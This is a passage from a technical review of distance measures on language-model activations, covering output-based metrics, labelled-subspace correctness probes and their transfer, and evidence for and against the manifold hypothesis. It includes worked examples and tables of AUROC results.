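Output-based distance can't be used in the usual way, with a large distance from reference activations treated as a reason for doubt. If a model answers one question with "Paris" and another with "Tokyo", each with a probability near 1, the distance between the predictions is close to the Fisher–Rao maximum of about 3.14, even though both questions may be familiar and both answers right. "Paris" and "banana" would be no further apart, because Fisher–Rao distance ignores what the tokens mean. Picozzi acknowledges this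 limit and notes that measuring how probability moves between separate sets of tokens also requires a distance between the tokens themselves.

Predictions that share a confident answer are close together whether the answer is right or wrong. If two predictions each give 0.99 to the same token, the Fisher–Rao distance between them is at most 0.28, even if they disagree completely about the other 0.01. A model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 both when someone asks which Australian city has the famous opera house and when someone asks for the capital. The second answer is wrong, but it lies close to the first, right one. *G* behaves in the same way at the final layer. Its total weight there is

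$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\sum_a p_a\lVert w_a-\bar w\rVert^2$$

As the probability of one token approaches 1, the mean row $\bar w$ approaches that token's row and every term in the sum approaches 0. The metric therefore shrinks wherever the model is confident, whether or not it is correct. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee correctness either, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

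The metric also has a serious weakness for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it counts two activations with nearly identical predictions as close, whatever their Euclidean distance. Mabrok (2026) presents this property as an advantage in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. But if an animal classifier gives a lorry the same probabilities as a typical horse, the distance between the two images is 0.

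The metric is also degenerate, meaning that it gives some steps a length of zero. Mabrok shows that the metric's rank at the final layer is at most one less than the number of possible outputs. In the earlier example of a classifier with 10 classes and activations of length 512, steps in at least 503 perpendicular directions therefore have zero length. A language model has far more possible outputs, and Picozzi cites work that reconstructs much of a prompt from its next-token probabilities, so an unfamiliar prompt may affect the small probabilities. When the prediction is confident, though, those effects can add only a little distance.

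When some directions have zero or nearly zero length, researchers calculate $G^{-1}q$ by adding a small multiple of a reference matrix *R* to *G*, much as shrinkage does for a covariance matrix. They usually choose the identity for *R*, which brings back some of the arbitrariness the metric was meant to remove, because the identity depends on the coordinates. Picozzi tested the effect of changing coordinates on 12 prompts in Pythia-410M. The direction of the step stayed the same to about 12 decimal places when he converted *R* along with the activations, but the median error was larger than the step itself when he used a new identity matrix in the new coordinates.

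The metric also takes a lot of computation. For one context in an 8-billion-parameter model, the approximation by Wang and colleagues takes the equivalent of about 280 partial runs of the model before any steering begins. Someone who already has two activations can run the rest of the model from each and compare the predictions, which takes only two partial runs and works even if the activations are far apart. The metric is worth computing mainly when we want to know which of many possible steps would change the output. Even then, it usually measures the change in the prediction of a single token. If a model is about to begin its reply with "The", a step that will later turn "Canberra" into "Sydney" may hardly change the next-token probabilities.

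Output certainty is the kind of certainty the metric can measure. At the final layer it adds little to entropy, because *H* depends only on the predicted probabilities and fixed weights. At earlier layers, the Jacobian adds information about how stable the prediction is. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 on two prompts, with the same probabilities for all other tokens, but the Jacobian is ten times as large for the second prompt. The entropies are equal, but the same small disturbance to the activation causes a divergence 100 times as large on the second prompt, so that answer is much easier to overturn. Such instability might also be a sign of error, but neither Picozzi nor Wang and colleagues test whether it separates right answers from wrong ones.

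## Straight-line distance in a small labelled subspace

Unlike the distances described so far, this one is built from examples of right and wrong answers. We look for the few directions that separate the two groups, then measure ordinary Euclidean distance using only those directions. This approach assumes that the choice of directions matters more than the choice of distance formula.

A simple calculation shows why this might be so. If wrong answers shift standard Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions by 5 along one direction, as in the earlier example, distance from the centroid separates them from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. Mahalanobis distance does no better, because the activations already have a variance of 1 in every direction. Someone who knows the direction can use position along it alone, which gives an AUROC of 0.9998.

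### Finding the directions

Cho and colleagues looked for such directions in their 11 models, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They gave a model a question twice, once followed by a right answer and once by a wrong one, and recorded the residual stream at the last token each time. Both texts have the same topic, so the difference between the two activations should mostly reflect the answer. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

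They found the subspace with partial least squares, which looks for directions along which activations vary together with the labels. Let $\mu_c$ be the centroid of the right answers, $\mu_i$ the centroid of the wrong ones and *p* the share of answers that are right. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for a direction *w* of length 1,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w^\top h,\,y)=p(1-p)\,w^\top(\mu_c-\mu_i)$$

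This is largest when *w* points from the wrong centroid to the right one, so the first direction is the difference between the two centroids. The method then removes from the activations whatever the first coordinate predicts and finds the next direction in what remains.

The "manifold" in the title of *The Confidence Manifold* is the flat subspace that these directions span. A flat subspace is a manifold, but the method doesn't follow any curves, and geodesic distance within the subspace is the same as Euclidean distance.

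The table gives the AUROC of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, inside subspaces of different sizes.

| Model | 1 dimension | 3 | 8 | 32 | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 5 |
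| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

All 11 models scored highest with 2 to 8 dimensions. Directions beyond that mostly fit chance patterns in the training labels. The exact number means little, since a separate run on Qwen2-7B peaked at 12 dimensions but scored only slightly higher than with 8 (0.929 compared with 0.924). The first direction alone provides most of the separation in every model.

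The choice of layer matters more than the number of dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 halfway through the model, then fell to 0.87 at the last layer.

### Confidence from two centroids

Inside the subspace, Cho and colleagues measure the Euclidean distance from a new activation to each centroid, $d_c$ for right answers and $d_i$ for wrong ones, and turn the two distances into a confidence score:

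$$\mathrm{conf}(h)=\frac{e^{-d_c}}{e^{-d_c}+e^{-d_i}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-d_c)}}$$

Suppose the subspace has two dimensions, with the right centroid at (2, 0) and the wrong one at (−2, 0). An activation at (1, 1) is 1.41 from the right centroid and 3.16 from the wrong one, so its confidence is 0.85. An activation at (0, 1) is equally far from both and gets 0.5.

The score depends only on the difference between the distances, so it doesn't measure familiarity. An activation at (101, 0) is 99 units from the nearer centroid and far from anything in the reference set, but its confidence is 0.98. Like Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score, it changes with the scale of the activations, so we have to calibrate it before treating it as a probability.

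The centroid score's main practical advantage is that its two means can be estimated from few labels. On GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Guessing gives 0.5, so 25 examples provide roughly 70% of the full-data improvement over guessing. Cho and colleagues instead describe the 25-example figure as 90% of the full-data value. On Qwen2-7B, the centroid score rose from 0.78 with 25 labels to 0.91 with 400, while a logistic regression in the same subspace rose from 0.79 to 0.89.

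### Why a shift in the mean is enough

Suppose the activations for right and wrong answers are two Gaussian clouds with different centroids and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The quadratic terms cancel, as they did between the classes of an image classifier, and the evidence for a right answer is linear in the activation:

$$\log\frac{p(h\mid\text{right})}{p(h\mid\text{wrong})}=(\mu_c-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}$$

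The best boundary between the clouds is therefore flat, so a method that can draw a curved one has no advantage. A curved boundary would help if, for example, the right answers lay on a circle and the wrong ones on a larger circle around it. The two centroids would then coincide, and no flat boundary could separate the groups.

A shared covariance makes the boundary flat, but Euclidean distance is justified only if the clouds are also roughly round, so that $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales the result. For example, suppose both clouds have variances of 100 and 1 along two axes, and their centroids are 2 apart along each axis. Comparing squared Euclidean distances then gives an AUROC of 0.61, while comparing squared Mahalanobis distances gives 0.92. Whether Euclidean distance is good enough therefore has to be tested.

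Cho and colleagues tested it by comparing several classifiers in an eight-dimensional subspace on nine models. The table gives the AUROC for five of those models. The kernel method is a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries.

| Model | Linear probe | Two centroids | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
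| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.857 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.846 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.880 |

They report that every method came within 0.02 of the linear probe. Distance to the two centroids and Mahalanobis distance did so on all nine models, but nearest neighbours fell more than 0.02 short on one model, the kernel method on two, and distance to the convex hull of each class on all nine. These exceptions strengthen the argument, because the more flexible methods did worse, and centroid distance came first or tied for first on eight models.

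Other checks on Qwen2-7B gave consistent results. Giving each class its own covariance raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.921, well within the variation between test folds. Splitting each class into two clusters lowered it to 0.886, and splitting each into three lowered it to 0.897, so each class seems to form a single cluster. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that linear probes and small neural networks differ by at most 0.01 in all 12 comparisons.

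Partial least squares may already have removed much of what a covariance matrix would correct, though, because in its standard form it produces coordinates that are uncorrelated across the training data. Outside the subspace, the scale of the coordinates can matter a lot. When Cho and colleagues compared distances to the two centroids using GPT-2's full, unscaled activations, the AUROC was 0.47, because a few very large coordinates dominated the distances. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised it to 0.72, and projecting onto the subspace raised it to 0.78. For the larger models, rescaling changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

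Full whitening appears to hurt performance when labels are scarce. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the two class means by the inverse covariance. On GPT-2's full activations, it reached only 0.55, while the first partial-least-squares direction, which leaves out the inverse, reached 0.72. Cho and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two classes' covariances. Errors in estimating a large covariance matrix from so few examples probably contributed too.

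### Distance from a separating plane

If the boundary is flat, we can also measure confidence as the distance from it. For a plane defined by $w^\top h+b=0$, the signed distance is

$$s(h)=\frac{w^\top h+b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

In the example with centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the plane halfway between them is the vertical axis, and the activation at (1, 1) is 1 unit from it. The activation's squared distances to the two centroids differ by 10 − 2 = 8, which is twice the gap between the centroids (4) times the activation's distance from the plane (1). Since the gap is fixed, ranking activations by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the plane.

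Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, use this kind of distance to judge emotion labels. They asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments that human raters had labelled, and trained a logistic regression for each pair of emotions to find a plane separating their activations. When a model named the wrong emotion, the activation tended to lie between the named and true emotions, closer to the plane than activations for right answers. A second logistic regression turned the distances at all layers into a probability that the answer was right.

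| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.813 | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.871 | 85.7% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 0.822 | 80.1% | 75.6% |

The probabilities were well calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.01 between the predicted and actual share of right answers. However, Choi and Weber used the true label to choose which plane to measure from. For a wrong answer, they used the plane between the named emotion and the true one. A system in use wouldn't know the true emotion, so it would have to pick the second emotion some other way, and its results could be worse. The accuracy baseline is also weak because it doesn't show whether distance adds anything to the model's own output probabilities.

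A well-calibrated probe may become poorly calibrated when the model's error rate changes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes linear probes that flag answers unsupported by a source text. Their probabilities were reliable at the overall error rate of 34.9%, but calibration error reached 0.121 on individual tasks.

### What the labels contribute

In Cho and colleagues' tests, measures without labels, such as activation length, distance from the nearest cluster and local intrinsic dimension, had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. These results support the case for directions, because the measures used the same activations but had no examples showing which differences matter.

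A direction can be consistent across questions and still fail to identify right answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated two directions from the same 50 multiple-choice science questions. The first was the average change in activation when a right answer replaced no answer, and the second was the average change when a right answer replaced a wrong one. The first varied much less from question to question, relative to its size, but in Gemma-2-2B it picked the right option only 27.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four. The second picked it 66.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the model's own probabilities. The first direction mostly reflects the presence of an answer, and subtracting wrong answers from right ones cancels that effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the two directions were nearly the same at one layer and both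 worked.

Like Cho and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues found that a simple difference of means was enough. Across five models, its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression trained on the same examples.

The choice of label also determines what the distance measures. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, grouped activations by the answer a model gave, right or wrong, to questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. Late in the network, the nearest centroid identified the given answer in 86% to 94% of test questions across four models. Centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer in only 61% to 75%. A small distance to a centroid built from given answers therefore indicates what the model is about to answer, not whether that answer is right. Rana also had to whiten the activations, because a few large coordinates would otherwise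 have determined every distance.

### Steering, erasure and alignment search

A probe can read a property that the model itself never uses. Cho and colleagues ran three further tests, which establish different things.

Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's answers. Cho and colleagues added multiples of the probe's direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards wrong answers and 52% with the strongest push towards right ones, a difference of 9.1 points before rounding. Random directions changed the error rate by less than a point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. An earlier version of the paper, covering nine models, gave 10.9 points and a subspace of 3 to 8 dimensions. The direction therefore has a modest influence on the answers. However, the answers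 were graded by counting words shared with reference answers, which is a crude test of correctness.

Erasure tests whether a linear probe depends on a particular direction in the activations. Removing one learned direction lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 on all five models tested, which shows that the probe depends on that direction. The signal could still have more than one dimension, because removing a single direction is in theory always enough to hide a yes-or-no property from a linear classifier.

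Distributed alignment search is meant to count the dimensions. It learns a rotation of the activations, trained so that swapping the first *k* coordinates between a right and a wrong example reverses the prediction. Cho and colleagues got the best results with 1 to 5 dimensions on five models, and conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five. But they ran the search on stored activations and tested whether the swap reversed a classifier's prediction, not the language model's. The result therefore limits how many dimensions the classifier needs, and the model's own computation may use more. The scores also varied little with the number of dimensions. On Llama-3.2-3B, they ranged from 0.935 to 0.944 between 1 and 32 dimensions.

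### Misconceptions and standard questions

The centroid score's advantage over asking the model depends on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared it with P(True), the probability that a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2-7B.

| Dataset | P(True) | Two centroids |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
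| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On misconceptions, the model's stated belief does not predict the truth, but the centroid score uses labels to identify which side is right. On the other three sets, the score can add little to the stated belief.

Some of the TruthfulQA result may reflect how the answers are written. GPT-2 knows very little, but its in-domain AUROC was 0.73 on TruthfulQA and 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of invented and genuine answers, compared with 0.58 on SciQ. Knowledge alone can hardly explain that pattern. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the cause, and the score was still 0.926 on Qwen2-7B when they reworded the answers. But their rewordings only added openings such as "To be precise" to the original answers.

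### Transfer between datasets

A subspace fitted to one dataset often fails on others. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, depending on the model. On HaluEval they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, which means the information was present, but along a direction almost at right angles to that of the TruthfulQA probe (cosine 0.08).

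Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, all with at least a billion parameters. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They are smaller and are not instruction-tuned, so size, instruction tuning or both could explain the gap.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts or logical inferences, worked well on other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the limit came from which examples the training labels covered. In a more basic case, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that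 in early layers, a probe trained on plain statements ranked nearly all negated statements the wrong way round.

The choice of metric also matters when we want to predict which probes will transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in Ying and colleagues' transfer results, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. For example, the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second, the second axis hardly affects either probe's score, and the weighted cosine is +0.98. Directions that look unrelated, or even opposite, can therefore rank answers nearly the same way.

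### The model's own answers

Cho and colleagues supplied the answers used in all their main results. In a detector's normal use, the model writes the answer, and its mistakes are ones to which it assigns relatively high probability. They tested this case with Qwen2-7B on CommonsenseQA, where the model replies with an option's letter and grading is exact. The AUROC was 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. They reported no figure for free-form answers to TruthfulQA because their two automatic judges disagreed too often.

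Armstrong and colleagues tried to use the direction learned from the science questions to improve free-form answers. For each trivia question, they generated five answers and kept the one furthest along that direction. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for always choosing a right answer when one of the five was right. They attribute the failure to format, because the direction came from short answers and the model often replied in full sentences. They did not test a direction learned from answers in the same format.

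## Whether activations lie on manifolds

Measuring distance along a surface makes sense only if activations lie on or near one. Researchers call this assumption the manifold hypothesis, but they use the name for at least three different claims. The single-manifold claim is that all the activations at a layer lie on one smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. The many-pieces claim is that they lie on a collection of surfaces, which may be separate or joined and may differ in dimension. The concept-curve claim is that the activation traces a curve or surface as a single quantity, such as the day of the week, changes.

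Mabrok assumes that, for each layer of a language model, every activation the layer can produce lies on a single smooth, connected manifold with far fewer dimensions than the activation vector. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) instead proposes that activations lie on many pieces, which might correspond to different subjects or concepts. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that the vectors in any small neighbourhood lie close to some manifold, which is enough to estimate dimension.

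A finite data set can't disprove the literal claim that activations lie on a single manifold, because we can always draw a smooth curve through a finite number of points. To test the claim, we have to limit how sharply the manifold may bend.

### What each distance assumes

Mahalanobis distance assumes only that activations form roughly elliptical clouds, so it doesn't depend on any of the three claims. The ViM residual assumes only that activations lie close to a flat subspace. Distance to the *k*-th neighbour can work when activations lie on many pieces, but it compares densities fairly only if the pieces have the same dimension.

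Measuring distance by shortest paths through a graph requires the activations to lie on a connected surface, or on one connected surface per class if we score each class separately, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The pullback Fisher metric doesn't depend on any of the claims about manifolds, because it doesn't use past activations. Distance in a labelled subspace requires the activations for right and wrong answers to have different means. A property that varies around a circle would be a problem for a one-dimensional probe, because no single direction puts the points of a circle in order.

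### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The single-manifold and many-pieces claims are usually taken to mean that activations can vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, so most of the evidence for either claim consists of estimates of intrinsic dimension.

A common estimator, TwoNN, is the two-neighbour case of the Levina–Bickel formula. It divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a small patch of an *m*-dimensional manifold, this ratio $\rho$ follows

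$$P(\rho\le x)=1-x^{-m}$$

The median ratio in $m$ dimensions is $2^{1/m}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. A related estimator, GRIDE, measures dimension at a larger scale by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th.

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that the estimated dimension in image classifiers rises over the early layers and then falls towards the output. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer also generalised better. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise and fall in transformers for proteins and images. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that the dimension also peaks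 in the middle layers of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Pythia language models, with a second peak near the output in Qwen, OLMo and Pythia.

The estimated dimensions are much smaller than the length of the vectors. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found mostly 5 to 38 dimensions in open-weight models with vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers, regardless of model size. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 15 to 26 dimensions at six layers of Gemma 2, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model. Mabrok's estimates for six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, were 1% to 3% of the vector length.

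### Errors from sample size and noise

Small samples make the estimates too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator on manifolds of known dimension and found that both underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. The formulas assume that a point's neighbours are close compared with the size of the manifold, which takes an enormous number of points in high dimensions. If we cut a cube in half along every axis, putting one point in each cell takes 32 points in 5 dimensions, about a million in 20 and about $10^{15}$ in 50. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore treats its estimates for networks as lower bounds. An estimate of 20 from ten thousand activations doesn't rule out a much higher true dimension.

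Noise has the opposite effect. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains that local estimators can greatly overestimate the dimension when the noise is about as large as the neighbourhoods they use. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little noise. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high, including an estimate of 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle.

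This can happen when the noise is large compared with the spacing between points. If the circle has a radius of 1, 500 evenly spaced points are about 0.013 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves a point by about 0.28, more than 20 times the spacing. A point's nearest neighbours then depend mostly on the noise, which has 32 dimensions. TwoNN's error exceeded the limit the project had set in advance, so the project drew no conclusions from its TwoNN measurements on the network.

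*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that noise raised the estimates of every method it tested. It also notes that the question of the data's dimension is partly ill-defined, because noise in all directions gives the data the full dimension of the space. Any lower estimate describes the data at a particular scale. Sample size and noise shift the estimate in opposite directions, so we can't treat an estimate for real activations as a lower or upper bound without knowing how noisy they are.

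### One word or many

The estimated dimension also depends on the input texts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) recorded last-token activations of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages that ended in a noun and 10,000 that ended in a preposition. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. Prepositions had the higher dimension when the researchers instead used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, so the first result does not by itself show that nouns have more varied meanings.

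Their explanation is that activations for the same word cluster together. Suppose each word ends *m* passages and the estimator uses the *k* nearest neighbours. If *k* is smaller than *m*, all the neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate measures how much one word's activation varies with context. Once *k* is at least twice *m*, both neighbours that GRIDE compares must come from other words, so the estimate measures how words differ from each other. With 10,000 passages, the change should begin at $10{,}000/k$ distinct words, or 78 words for $k=128$.

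The original comparison used more than 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four passages each on average, but only about 43 prepositions, with over 200 passages each. A neighbourhood of 128 therefore had to include many different nouns but could often contain just one preposition, so the two estimates were measuring different things.

Osman and colleagues tested the rule by varying the number of nouns from 1 to 10,000 and *k* from 16 to 512. The change came where the formula predicted, and they found the same pattern in seven other models. They also checked the clustering directly and found that in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours came from the same word. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets of nouns, still far above chance.

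Over much of the network, the activations form a separate cloud for each word, which gives some support to the many-pieces claim. But the clouds could also be dense regions of one large surface, and a dimension estimate can't distinguish these two possibilities.

### Can dimension rise from layer to layer?

Schulte and Rügamer object that the rise in dimension over the early layers can't be real. Almost every layer of a network is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it can multiply the distance between two points by at most some constant *L*. If *N* balls of radius *r* cover the activations before a layer, then *N* balls of radius *Lr* cover its outputs. On an *m*-dimensional manifold, the number of balls needed grows as $r^{-m}$ when *r* shrinks, so the layer can't increase *m*. They prove this for two formal definitions of dimension, and show it also holds for a union of manifolds.

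The estimates rise anyway, including those for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms, because a consistent bias could not turn a flat or falling curve into a rising one.

The conclusion is right about the mathematical dimension, which concerns vanishingly small distances. But the estimates use distances between actual neighbours, and may still describe something real at that scale. For example, if a ribbon is 10 centimetres long and a thousandth of a millimetre wide, with points about a tenth of a millimetre apart, any estimator would give a dimension of one. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width to a centimetre, the estimate rises to two, although the mathematical dimension was two all along.

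In a language model, attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the last token's activation at one layer doesn't depend only on its activation at the layer below. If all prompts have the same length and end in "the", their last-token activations are identical until attention adds this information. The theorem applies to the activations of all the tokens taken together, so the dimension at a single position can rise from one layer to the next without contradicting it.

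### The rejection for token embeddings

Researchers who estimate the dimension of activations assume that they lie on a manifold, at least locally, and then measure its dimension. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) instead introduces a test that could reject the manifold hypothesis, and applies it to input embeddings, the vectors at the start of the residual stream.

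One test of the manifold hypothesis is to count, for each token, how many other tokens lie within a distance *r*. On an *m*-dimensional manifold, this number grows as $r^m$, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of *r* is a straight line with slope *m*. The test rejects the hypothesis at a token if the slope changes and the change is significant at the 0.001 level.

They also test a looser structure, called a fibre bundle, in which a surface can have extra dimensions at small scales. A long, narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional at distances greater than its width. The slope cannot rise as *r* grows in a fibre bundle, so a significant rise is evidence against one. The slope does rise around a point on a string near where it is attached to a sheet of paper, because the count at first includes only points along the string and then includes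 points across the sheet.

The table gives their results for four open-weight models. The column for chance is simply 0.001 times the number of tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Chance | Fibre bundle rejected | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
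| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The rejections amount to about 0.1% of each vocabulary, so the abstract's "frequently rejected" seems too strong. Chance alone would produce about as many rejections if the p-values for individual tokens are not corrected for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-value for each test is corrected. If all the p-values are, the counts are far above chance.

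Even on the less favourable reading, seven tokens across the four models still have p-values below 0.05 after the strictest common correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tokens tested. Every model has at least one such token. If the test's other assumptions hold, one real violation refutes the claim that all of a model's embeddings lie on a single manifold.

The main assumption is about the manifold's reach, which is small if the surface bends sharply or comes close to touching itself. On the rolled-up sheet with turns a millimetre apart, the reach is at most half a millimetre. A ball more than a millimetre in radius includes points from the next turn, so the slope changes even though the sheet is smooth. Robinson and colleagues chose a limit for the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A rejection therefore means that the embeddings either have a corner,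 junction or other irregularity near that token, or lie on a smooth surface that bends more tightly than the limit allows. Tight bends are also a problem for distance methods, because they make distances along the surface unstable.

Robinson and colleagues' second argument uses many more tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their estimates of dimension at small radii vary widely within a single model. In GPT-2, a quarter of tokens have an estimate of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. Some of this spread must be estimation error. For most of Llemma-7B's tokens, the estimate equals the number of components in the vector, which suggests that they found no low-dimensional structure at that scale.

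The irregular tokens are often word fragments or tokens that can appear only at the start of a word. Some are words with several uses, such as "affect" and "monitor", and Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause some of the irregularities.

### Evidence from later layers

An input embedding depends only on its token, while later activations also depend on the text before it. Mabrok accepts the result for embeddings but proposes that the transformer's later processing arranges activations on a smooth manifold. He cites his low estimates of the activations' dimension as confirmation. But low estimates are equally compatible with activations lying on many pieces that don't together form a manifold. For example, two sheets of paper that cross each other are two-dimensional almost everywhere, but they don't form a manifold because they don't resemble a single plane near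 the line where they meet.

Robinson and colleagues argue that irregularities persist beyond the embeddings. They prove that if the set of tokens isn't a manifold, the sets of sequences of two consecutive lengths can't both be manifolds, so lengthening the context doesn't permanently remove the irregularities. They also prove that for generic transformers, meaning all but exceptional choices of the model's function, the irregularities carry through to the output if we collect enough output tokens. More than $2wd/\ell$ tokens are enough, where *w* is the number of tokens in the context, $\ell$ is the length of the vectors and *d* is the dimension of a manifold that contains the embeddings. For Mistral-7B, taking *d* to be the median dimension of 48, this is 97 tokens.

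These theorems describe what happens in general, and a trained transformer could be an exception. Robinson and colleagues didn't test activations at later layers or measure whether prompts with irregular tokens produce less stable answers. Their test works on any set of points, so researchers could apply it to later layers. They would have to choose the prompts carefully, because the clustering that Osman and colleagues found would change the slope wherever a ball grew beyond the cloud for one word.

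*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) studied a different kind of network, an agent trained to play a game. It found that the local dimension of the agent's internal states varied in ways that don't fit a single manifold. The dimension was higher near goals, and also in complex situations where the agent appeared unsure what to do. This suggests that local dimension is linked to output certainty but would be difficult to use as a measure of it, since a high dimension could mean either that the agent is near a goal or that it is unsure.

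### Curvature and the reconstruction of activations

Zaher and colleagues assume that activations lie on a manifold and ask whether its shape explains how hard they are to reconstruct. They used 844 published sparse autoencoders from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. That sum stays within a flat subspace, so it should fit a curved surface poorly. For example, a circle of radius 1 curves 0.005 units away from a tangent line after 0.1 units along the line, and 0.13 units away after 0.5.

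One way to measure curvature is to fit a flat patch to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then compare the share of the variation that each patch misses. The larger patch misses a larger share if the surface is curved, and about the same share if it is flat.

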